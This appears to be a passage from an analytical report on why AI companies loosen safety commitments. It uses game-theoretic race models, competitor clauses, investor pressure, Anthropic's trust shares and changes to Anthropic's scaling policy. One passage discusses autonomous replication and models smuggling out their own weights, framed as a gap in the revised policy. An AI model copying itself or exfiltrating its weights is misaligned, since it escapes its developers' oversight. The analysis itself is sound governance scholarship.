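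The investigator can also compare Tern with another company. Osprey sells similar models to similar civilian customers, and its staff read the same study, but it received no letter and kept its own ban. This suggests that the letter led Tern to drop its ban. Collier argues that such comparisons urgently need support from evidence within each case. Osprey might have kept its ban for an unrelated reason, such as its founder having once been a prisoner. Close matches are also scarce in practice, because only twelve developers have published safety frameworks. Companies also respond to each other's decisions. Osprey may have kept its ban because Tern had dropped one, hoping to win over Tern's unhappy customers.

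### Reasons given in public

Most investigators never see a company's internal emails and have to rely on the reasons it gives, which it chooses to suit its audience. It might tell regulators that it now understands the risk better, investors that a large market has opened, and its own staff that it had no choice. All of these could be partly true.

A claim of coercion needs as much checking as a claim of new evidence. Kiener notes that coercion can reduce a person's blame for what they did, which gives an embarrassed company a reason to exaggerate the threat it faced. A company that hopes to sell to the same government again has a reason to play down the threat, and may describe giving in as a change of mind.

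A legal duty to explain changes doesn't solve this either. California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within thirty days. Zhu observes that a justification explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened some commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, but it did not mention that it had also removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers cannot tell whether the published reasons apply to that promise.

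Leaving a change off a list of revisions does not prove a bad motive. Zhu considers whether the people who write these lists describe the revision as they understood it and overlook other changes. That would explain why the lists are incomplete, but not why companies omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Zhu thinks this imbalance fits organisations that present one set of rules and follow another.

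A stated reason for weakening a commitment is more credible if somebody wrote it down before the decision than if it first appears in the announcement. It is also more credible if giving it hurts the speaker, or if the company gives the same reason to audiences who want to hear different things.

### More than one cause

Process tracing is simplest when only one explanation can be true. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) calls such cases exceedingly rare in social science. Two causes can work independently, or combine to produce an outcome that neither would have produced alone. In either case, a smoking gun for one cause does little to rule out the other.

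A decision is overdetermined when two or more causes were present and each would have been enough by itself. Suppose the chief executive had never written that email, and the minutes showed that the board was ready to lift the whole ban because of the study alone, and equally ready to lift it because of the letter alone. Tern would then have lifted the ban even if either one had been missing. The usual test for a cause is whether the decision would have been different without it. By that test, neither the study nor the letter seems to have caused the vote, though together they plainly explain it.

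If the letter and the study were each enough to move the board, the ministry could withdraw its letter and Tern would still have no reason to restore the ban. If it took both, removing either one might be enough to bring the ban back. An investigator can sometimes learn more by asking separately why Tern acted at all, why it acted in May and why it lifted the whole ban, because the answers may involve different causes.

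One cause can also work through another. The ministry's threat is believable because its contractors could switch to Petrel within weeks. If Tern were the only supplier of such models, a ban on Tern would leave those contractors without one, and Tern could reasonably expect the ministry to back down. A year of competition alone had not persuaded Tern to drop its own ban, but without competition the threat might have failed, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the decision was due to each. Only the ministry coerced Tern, though, because Petrel made no threat.

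Chains of causes can be longer. A parliament might drop an AI safety bill, freeing a rival to release a model early. That release might alarm a company's investors, who then press its board to abandon a promised pause. The minutes of that board meeting would mention the investors but probably not the bill.

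## How competition erodes a promise to stop

All AI companies might prefer that everyone pause when models become too dangerous, yet each might still break its own promise to pause. In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). All the companies would be better off cooperating, but each believes it does better by defecting. A two-firm game shows how this can happen without anyone making a threat.

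### Two firms and one promise

Suppose two rival AI companies, Tern and Petrel, have each promised to pause training if their models reach a dangerous threshold. Both reach it in the same week, and each must decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the two companies. Tern's number comes first.

| | Petrel keeps its promise | Petrel drops it |
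|---|---|---|
| Tern keeps its promise | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Tern drops it | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Petrel keeps its promise, Tern gets 5 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping it. If Petrel drops its promise, Tern gets 2 by dropping its own and nothing by keeping it. Tern does better by dropping its promise either way. Petrel faces the same choice, so both drop their promises and get 2, when they could have had 4 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading laboratories. Trust doesn't help, because Tern would gain by dropping its promise even if it were certain that Petrel would keep its own.

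Now suppose that if only one company breaks its promise, customers leave it or the law punishes it, which lowers the value of doing so from 5 to 3. Tern's best choice now depends on p, its estimate of the probability that Petrel will keep its promise. Keeping its own promise is worth 4p to Tern on average, and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping it is therefore at least as good as dropping it if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means that p must be at least 2/3.

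If Tern puts the chance at 60%, it drops a promise that both companies would have liked to keep. A rumour that Petrel is about to release something might be enough to raise Tern's estimate that high, even if Petrel has done nothing wrong.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose a ministry also imposes a penalty c on any company that keeps the promise. Keeping it is now worth 4p − c to Tern, which is at least as much as breaking it only if p ≥ (2 + c)/3. With a penalty of 0.4, Tern must be at least 80% sure that Petrel will keep the promise. If c exceeds 1, Tern drops the promise even if it is certain that Petrel will keep it.

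Below that level, the penalty needed to make Tern drop its promise depends on how much Tern trusts its rival. If Tern is certain that Petrel will keep its promise, the ministry needs a penalty above 1. If Tern is only 75% sure, keeping the promise is worth 3 and dropping it is worth 2.75, so a penalty above 0.25 is enough. In this example, competition cuts the required penalty to about a quarter, although competition alone would not have made Tern drop the promise.

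In such a case, neither cause is enough on its own. With p at 75% and a penalty of 0.4, Tern drops the promise, but it would keep it if either the penalty or the doubt about Petrel disappeared. The ministry might not even have to threaten Tern. If Tern hears that the ministry has threatened Petrel, Tern's estimate of p falls, and Tern may drop its promise.

A penalty f for dropping the promise has the opposite effect. The condition becomes p ≥ (2 − f)/3, so with a penalty of 0.5 Tern needs to be only 50% sure that Petrel will keep its promise, and with a penalty of 2 Tern keeps its own whatever Petrel does. A reward of the same size for keeping the promise would have the same effect. In the original dilemma, where being the only one to break the promise was worth 5, the condition is p ≥ 2 − f, so a penalty smaller than 1 changes nothing. A weak law can therefore be enough to make a company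 keep a promise that customers already reward, but may have no effect if customers don't reward it.

### What the game leaves out

Real companies have more than one rival. Suppose Tern gets nothing for keeping its promise if any one of four rivals drops its own, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping it. With one rival, 90% would be well above the two-thirds that Tern needs, but the chance that all four keep their promises is about 66%, just short of that threshold.

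The companies in the game also choose only once. If they face the same choice again and again, each can respond to a broken promise by never keeping its own again. Even in the original dilemma, a company that breaks its promise would then gain 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) but lose 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Keeping the promise is better if the chance of another round is always more than one in three. Companies that expect the contest to end soon, with one winner, have less reason to fear retaliation.

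The table also leaves out the public, and what is best for both companies may still be bad for everyone else. The payoffs are invented, and disagreements about competition in AI are often about whether breaking a promise alone is worth closer to 5 or to 3.

### A race with many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

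A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster without any benefit. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with a larger μ, because capability then affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

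Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

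Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more. When every team knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when it sees a rival close behind than when it has a big lead.

Some of these results reverse under other assumptions in the same paper. If each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that version, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

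The finding about information applies to capability, and information about safety can have the opposite effect. In the game with Tern and Petrel, evidence that Petrel is keeping its promise raises p and makes Tern more likely to keep its own. A company may therefore speed up its rivals by publishing its capability test scores and slow them down by letting outsiders check its safeguards.

The model also assumes a race with a single finish line, whereas AI companies have so far released one AI system after another, with several companies close together. This makes repeated play a more realistic assumption and the model's most pessimistic numbers less realistic. Felstead uses the result on enmity to argue that laboratories should work together, for example by testing each other's models or agreeing in advance to pause at certain thresholds. Antitrust law may limit such agreements.

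### Competitor clauses

In 2023, METR made a non-binding suggestion that companies include an escape clause in their safety commitments in case rivals press ahead. Several developers have similar terms, and Anthropic had such a term in a footnote.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a clause that lets the company lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, in response to a less careful rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still assessing Astra under that framework, though it had announced two weeks earlier that it would revise it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. The announcement left open whether OpenAI would keep the clause.

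Google DeepMind measures dangerous capabilities against "widely available" models. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of its framework, unlike version 2.0, also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Google DeepMind has since moved to version 3.1. Before Meta revised its framework in April 2026, the threshold was a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only matched one already on the market would not have reached it.

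These wordings would have different effects in a race. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so it can weaken its safeguards towards those of the least careful developer but not below them. Two companies with this clause could not undercut each other in turn, because only the more careful one may weaken its safeguards. A test of added risk sets no such limit. If ten releases in a row each add 2% to the existing risk, every company can truthfully say that it added little, but the total risk rises by 22%.

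Stelling and colleagues warn that when one developer lowers its standards, it also lowers the baseline for the others. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forum has the opposite concern, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Competitor clauses can reflect existing competitive pressure or create new pressure, depending partly on how well companies can monitor each other. Suppose Tern can watch Petrel and respond at once. With a competitor clause, Tern gets 4 if Petrel keeps its promise and about 2 if Petrel doesn't, but never 0. Tern can then make the promise without trusting Petrel, and Petrel gains little by cheating because Tern will follow. In that case the clause reflects pressure that already existed. It may even make the promise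 more durable, because without the clause a company in Tern's position would probably rewrite the promise once keeping it hurt its business too much.

But companies see little of each other's safeguards, and each decides for itself whether a rival's are comparable. Tern might misjudge Petrel's safeguards and loosen its own rules unnecessarily. A careless developer that never made a promise could also give every other company grounds to loosen its rules, including companies that had lost no customers to it. To that extent, the clause does create pressure to loosen safety rules. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, and in August 2026 the company slowed its work on Astra rather than invoke the clause.

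A promise that depends on what rivals do can also slow a race. In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### Would rivals really not slow down?

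Companies that loosen a pause commitment often assume that their rivals would never pause. That assumption became harder to take for granted in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July, employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. The Decoder pointed out that they were asking only for the ability to slow down if needed, not for a pause, and that they thought no company or country could do it alone.

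On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just written that no laboratory could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

These statements are weaker evidence than they appear. In both versions of the game, Tern is better off if Petrel keeps its promise, whatever Tern intends to do. A company that planned to race ahead would also want its rivals to slow down and would have reason to say so. The statements suggest the companies see the danger and would like a joint slowdown, but they don't show that any company would pause alone.

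The proposals mostly depend on others joining in. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stand in the way. The White House does not want to lose the American lead over China, and a company that trusts every American rival may still doubt the Chinese ones. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework they all agree on. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the laboratories together with government measures "that shift incentives". In the game, such measures would penalize dropping the promise or reward keeping it.

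OpenAI's pause in August is better evidence, because the company gave something up and acted about a month before the laboratories changed course together. At least one leading developer was willing to slow down without waiting for an agreement. But the break-in at Hugging Face had given OpenAI a reason to stop that was unrelated to its rivals.

### Would a pause cost the lead?

The same episode delayed OpenAI's research. The company also estimated that its new monitoring, which checks a model's internal activity as it works, adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

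Even a company with no rivals would have to pay for the monitoring, and OpenAI did not estimate how much it lost because others kept going. It decided the safeguards were good enough for release just 25 days after it first warned about Astra. A delay that short may do little harm to a leading company, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the effect of a year-long pause.

The harm a pause does to a company also depends on how far ahead the company is. In the race model, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead, so a three-week pause might do little harm to a company six months ahead but a lot to one whose rival will release a similar model within days. Outsiders can seldom check a company's claim that a pause would lose it the lead, because they don't know what rivals have ready.

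### Is it safer to have a careful company in front?

The usual justification for staying in the race is that if careful companies stop, careless ones will lead. This may be right, but it leaves out how the careful company affects everyone else.

Suppose a careful company has a one-in-three chance of winning the race, and the AI it would build carries a 10% risk of disaster. Its rivals would run a 30% risk if it stayed out, but a 40% risk if it competes, because they cut corners to keep up with it. With the careful company in the race, the overall risk is a third of 10% plus two-thirds of 40%, which is 30%, the same as if it had stayed out. Its participation makes the world safer if rivals respond less strongly than this, and more dangerous if they respond more strongly.

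Armstrong and colleagues' model can't show whether a company that cares more about safety than its rivals lowers the risk by competing, because all the teams in it have the same motives. It does give some reason for concern, since an extra team raises the risk in most versions. But it omits that a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous AI systems and may persuade others to copy its safeguards.

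The argument also depends on the company staying careful. If it has to loosen its promises to stay ahead, its own risk rises from 10% towards its rivals' level. In the example, any such rise means its participation does more harm than good.

### Competing to be safer

Some people think competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Felstead accepts that safe AI could be profitable if customers demand it or if companies fear expensive regulation. Stelling and colleagues describe another route, in which one developer adopts a measure, making it harder for the others to call it impractical.

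There are signs that AI companies match their rivals' safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, though governments were also asking for such frameworks by the time Google DeepMind published. More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading laboratories, with offices, badges and company laptops. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI may have been matching its rival, but it also had its own reasons to invite inspectors after the break-in at Hugging Face.

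Every framework that Stelling and colleagues graded fell well short of the best practices already in use, which suggests that the companies were not competing hard to make the best promises. If they had been, they should have copied more of each other's. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers got the top score. On risk governance, G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 16% or less.

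Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn, or that companies further from the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to deliver. The second explanation fits a race to the bottom, since a promise to stop barely constrains a company until it is close to having to stop. But it can't be the full explanation, because Anthropic is at the frontier and had the highest governance score, at 49%.

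Competition probably affects some promises more than others. A company can advertise outside evaluators or a detailed safety report while it goes on selling its models. A pause gives customers nothing new to buy, and most of the people it protects are not customers. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that AI companies might measure success as airlines do, by whether they avoid crashes. But an airline's customers are themselves at risk in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a careful airline.

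## Investors and the need for capital

AI companies need enormous sums to train and run their models, and investors usually want a return. Critics therefore often blame "investor pressure" when a company loosens a safety promise. The term can mean several things, one of which is mostly an indirect effect of competition.

### What "investor pressure" can mean

A shareholder may explicitly demand that a company weaken a safety commitment. For example, a fund might offer to invest another $5 billion only if the company drops its promise to delay risky releases. Such an offer is normally an inducement and not coercion, because no company is entitled to new money.

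Managers may also act on what they think shareholders want. An executive who expects a three-month delay to lower the share price may decide against it before any shareholder complains. Such a decision leaves little evidence of shareholder influence, and the executive may be wrong about what shareholders want.

A company may also depend on new capital to keep competing. If its own revenue can't pay for as many chips as its rivals have, it has to stay attractive to investors, whether or not they ask for anything.

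Investors' explicit demands and managers' anticipation of them are both causes distinct from competition, because even a monopolist can have impatient shareholders. The need for capital, however, would mostly disappear if the company's rivals did, because it would no longer have to match their spending.

Some of the need for capital might remain even without competition, because companies sign long contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Competition may have led Anthropic to sign these contracts, but the company would owe the money even if every rival agreed to pause training. It could keep selling its existing models during a pause,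 but the revenue might not cover contracts it signed expecting rapid growth.

### The Gulf memo

The best-documented case of dependence on capital comes from a message that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent to staff in July 2025. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and Anthropic had refused Saudi money on national security grounds. However, Oladimeji (2025) noted in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* that the company had accepted money from entities linked to other Gulf states.

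In the leaked message, dated 20 July, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as calling this "a real downside". The region had $100 billion or more to invest, and without that money, Amodei wrote, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". According to The American Bazaar, he had in mind a narrow, purely financial investment.

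Two Gulf funds soon invested in Anthropic. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in a $13 billion funding round. TechBriefly (2026) reported that the Qatari fund also invested in the $30 billion round of February 2026, which Abu Dhabi's MGX helped to lead. Both funds joined the $65 billion round that followed. Zawya reported the Qatari fund's participation, and GIC, a Singaporean fund that also invested in the round, reported MGX's.

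Amodei's explanation is fairly credible because he gave it in private, before the deals, and it was embarrassing when it leaked. But he was writing to employees who might object, which gave him a reason to make the choice sound unavoidable. It is hard to check whether the choice was unavoidable. Mowshowitz calculates that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, which suggests it was not short of cash. But the remaining money would cover only about a sixth of its computing commitments, and the announcements don't show how much of the money raised came from the Gulf.

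If Amodei's account is right, competition was the underlying cause, because he wanted the money to keep up with rivals. There is no sign that a Gulf investor had asked Anthropic to change anything. The decision also did not break a safety commitment. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an "ethical reversal", which is fair given Amodei's earlier position. But Anthropic's safety framework dealt with dangerous models, not with who could own shares, and the message concerned the Emirates and Qatar rather than Saudi Arabia.

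### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Investors were more active in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for keeping its limits on military use. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) draws on seven people familiar with the talks between Anthropic and its investors. Amodei had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives, and some investors were lobbying their own contacts in the Trump administration.

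The investors wanted a settlement. They told Anthropic that they still supported the company, but some complained to Reuters that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials when he should have built good relations with them. Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand. Reuters did not report that any investor had asked Anthropic to drop its limits.

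Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Six is a small sample of about 270 shareholders, and the largest, who matter most, said little in public.

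Amazon's silence may be more revealing, because it had plenty of reason to speak up. It had billions of dollars in Anthropic, which was also the biggest user of its Trainium chips. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that when the subject came up at a meeting between Jassy and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side. But investors did not always stay silent because they disapproved. One told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, and another feared making things worse.

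Investors had much more to fear from the label than from losing the Pentagon's business. The contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Sales to businesses made up about 80% of revenue, and some of those customers might leave if the government barred its contractors from using Claude. The investors were mostly passing on pressure from the government, since they would have had little reason to call without Hegseth's threat. Anthropic kept the core of its limits, so investors did not change the commitment in this case, but their calls show that they will contact management when a commitment threatens sales.

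### OpenAI's investors

OpenAI's investors have won more. On 17 November 2023 the company's board, which investors had no power to elect, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. His return followed an employee revolt and, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), huge pressure from investors. The investors wanted to reinstate Altman, not to change a safety rule, and an independent review later found that trust between him and the board had broken down. The employee revolt alone might have been enough to bring him back. Still, the board could not make its decision hold, even though it had full legal authority over the company.

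In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and would receive any profits above a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI had long presented this arrangement as a protection for its mission.

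In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It also removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the directors, which OpenAI had at first planned to take away. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had a say in the change, secured a rule that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

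OpenAI met SoftBank's condition about its structure before the deadline. This is good evidence that investors helped end the cap on profits, although OpenAI also wanted the change so that it could raise more money. It is not evidence that investors weakened OpenAI's safety framework. On paper, the new rule for directors even gives safety decisions some protection from shareholders.

### What the trust and the founders' share can block

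Anthropic has tried to protect itself from shareholders more directly. It filed to go public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion the next month. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put safety ahead of profit, but they have wide leeway to decide what benefits the public. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

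Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that provide firmer protection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds one share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and on the remaining directors. Neither share pays its holder anything. Public shareholders split the other 49.9% of the vote, and many of the shares held by strategic partners such as Amazon and Google have no vote.

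| What might happen | The trust's share | The founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders try to elect their own directors | Stops them for most seats | Stops them for the rest |
| Shareholders propose a resolution calling for faster releases | Has no vote on it | Can defeat it |
| A buyer offers a very high price for the company | Can elect directors who would refuse | Can vote against a sale |
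| Management weakens a safety commitment | Gives no veto, but can replace most directors | Offers no check, because founders run the company |
| Investors sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones | Cannot stop them | Cannot stop them |

The trust is weaker than some descriptions suggest, including Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Apart from a narrow right to approve certain risk reports, the trust mostly has to work through the directors it picks.

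The trust also has to appoint its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties. The agreement governing the trust was still secret.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote their share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, who would then decide the matter. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but sees it as a body for good governance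 more than for AI safety. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

Until then, Mowshowitz finds, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff and investors had to revolt to overturn the board's decision. At Anthropic, the founders and staff could win a similar dispute through a formal process that excludes outside investors. This power protects the company's commitments only as long as the founders want to keep them. The founders also have money at stake. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own about a tenth of Anthropic, and would own about 2% after donating the 80% of their shares that they have pledged.

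Neither share removes the need for capital. Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The special shares would stop investors from voting to end a pause, but the founders could still end it themselves if they were worried about the next sale of shares.

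### What would prove that an investor changed a commitment

As in Tern's case, the best evidence would be an earlier request to change a particular safety commitment, this time from an investor, along with minutes or emails showing that the company acted on it. The investor would also need a reason to want the change even if rivals had kept their own promises, such as a revenue target for that year. Otherwise, competition could be the whole explanation.

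No public case meets this standard for a safety commitment. SoftBank's condition comes closest because it was explicit and came before the change, but the cap on profits was a rule about money and control rather than a safety commitment. Amodei's memo gives the company's own explanation of a decision but contains no investor demand. Anthropic's investors made requests during the Pentagon dispute, but the limits remained.

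It is harder to prove that a company acted on what it expected investors to want, because there is no request to find. The best evidence would be an internal document in which executives rejected a pause because of its likely effect on the share price. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. That suggests Anthropic cares what investors think. But companies write these documents to sell shares, so a change of tone in one doesn't show that the company has changed its policy.

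The timing of funding rounds is weaker evidence of investor pressure than it seems. Anthropic announced its $30 billion round on 12 February 2026 and withdrew its pause commitment 12 days later. OpenAI published its competitor clause about two weeks after announcing the SoftBank deal. If investors had insisted on either change, they would more likely have done so before promising the money, although a company could have agreed privately to make the change afterwards. Both companies also raise money so often that a policy change in almost any month would fall close to a funding round or a share sale.

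## Revisions explained by a better understanding of the risk

A company may also loosen a commitment without any pressure from rivals, investors or governments, because it has learned that the commitment was a mistake. The first safety frameworks set rules for abilities that no model yet had, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong.

### When loosening is correct

The argument for such a revision is that the original rule was a guess, because nobody had seen the danger yet, and that the company has since learned that the rule is too strict or guards against the wrong thing. The argument also requires that the new rule still cover whatever danger remains.

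A company that says it revised a rule because it understands the risk better can be wrong in several ways. If it says the old rule was a guess, that is false if it had good evidence when it wrote the rule. If it says it has learned something since, that is false if its reason for the change would have been just as good on the day it published the rule. If it says the rule did not match the risk, that is false if the harm can still happen in the way the rule was meant to prevent. And even if the company is right about the route to harm it discusses, the new rule is inadequate if it allows harm by another route that the old one blocked.

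A sound argument for a revision may not be the reason the company made it. A company might drop a badly designed rule because a rival was about to overtake it, and find the sound argument afterwards. Judging why a company revised a commitment therefore means considering when it did so and what it would have lost by keeping the old rule, as well as its reasoning.

### Anthropic's replication threshold and testing schedule

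Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft. Under the 2023 policy, a model needed ASL-3 if it showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic must then test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but it does not have to apply ASL-3.

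Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold so that it would have one while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that replication abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic thus openly conceded that the original threshold was a guess, but it cited no experiment or study that had changed its view.

It also added a threshold for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. This threshold may be closer to the real danger, but it is also a much higher bar. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the revision, notes that the new policy barely mentioned autonomous replication and did not deal with models that smuggle out their own weights. The old policy had aimed at "containment", which covers both escape by a model and theft by outsiders. The new one covered only security,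 which may have reopened a route to harm.

The same revision lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, after Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline. Anthropic had plausibly learned something here, since it could hardly have known in 2023 that frequent testing would leave its teams too little time to improve the tests. A large enough increase in a model's training would still trigger a new round of tests early. Anthropic set a calendar limit for improvements made after training, such as better prompting, because it had no way to measure how much they add, so the six-month interval was a guess, as the three-month one had been.

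A third change is harder to defend. The 2023 policy required a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold, and Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin. It then dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. That is a good reason to doubt the number six, but a company that can't predict how quickly a model will become dangerous needs a larger margin rather than a less specific one.

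Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Lovely (2025) drew attention to the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* two months later, when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added, correctly, that it had defined the abilities that would call for ASL-4, but it had not produced the detailed warning tests in the original promise.

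### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

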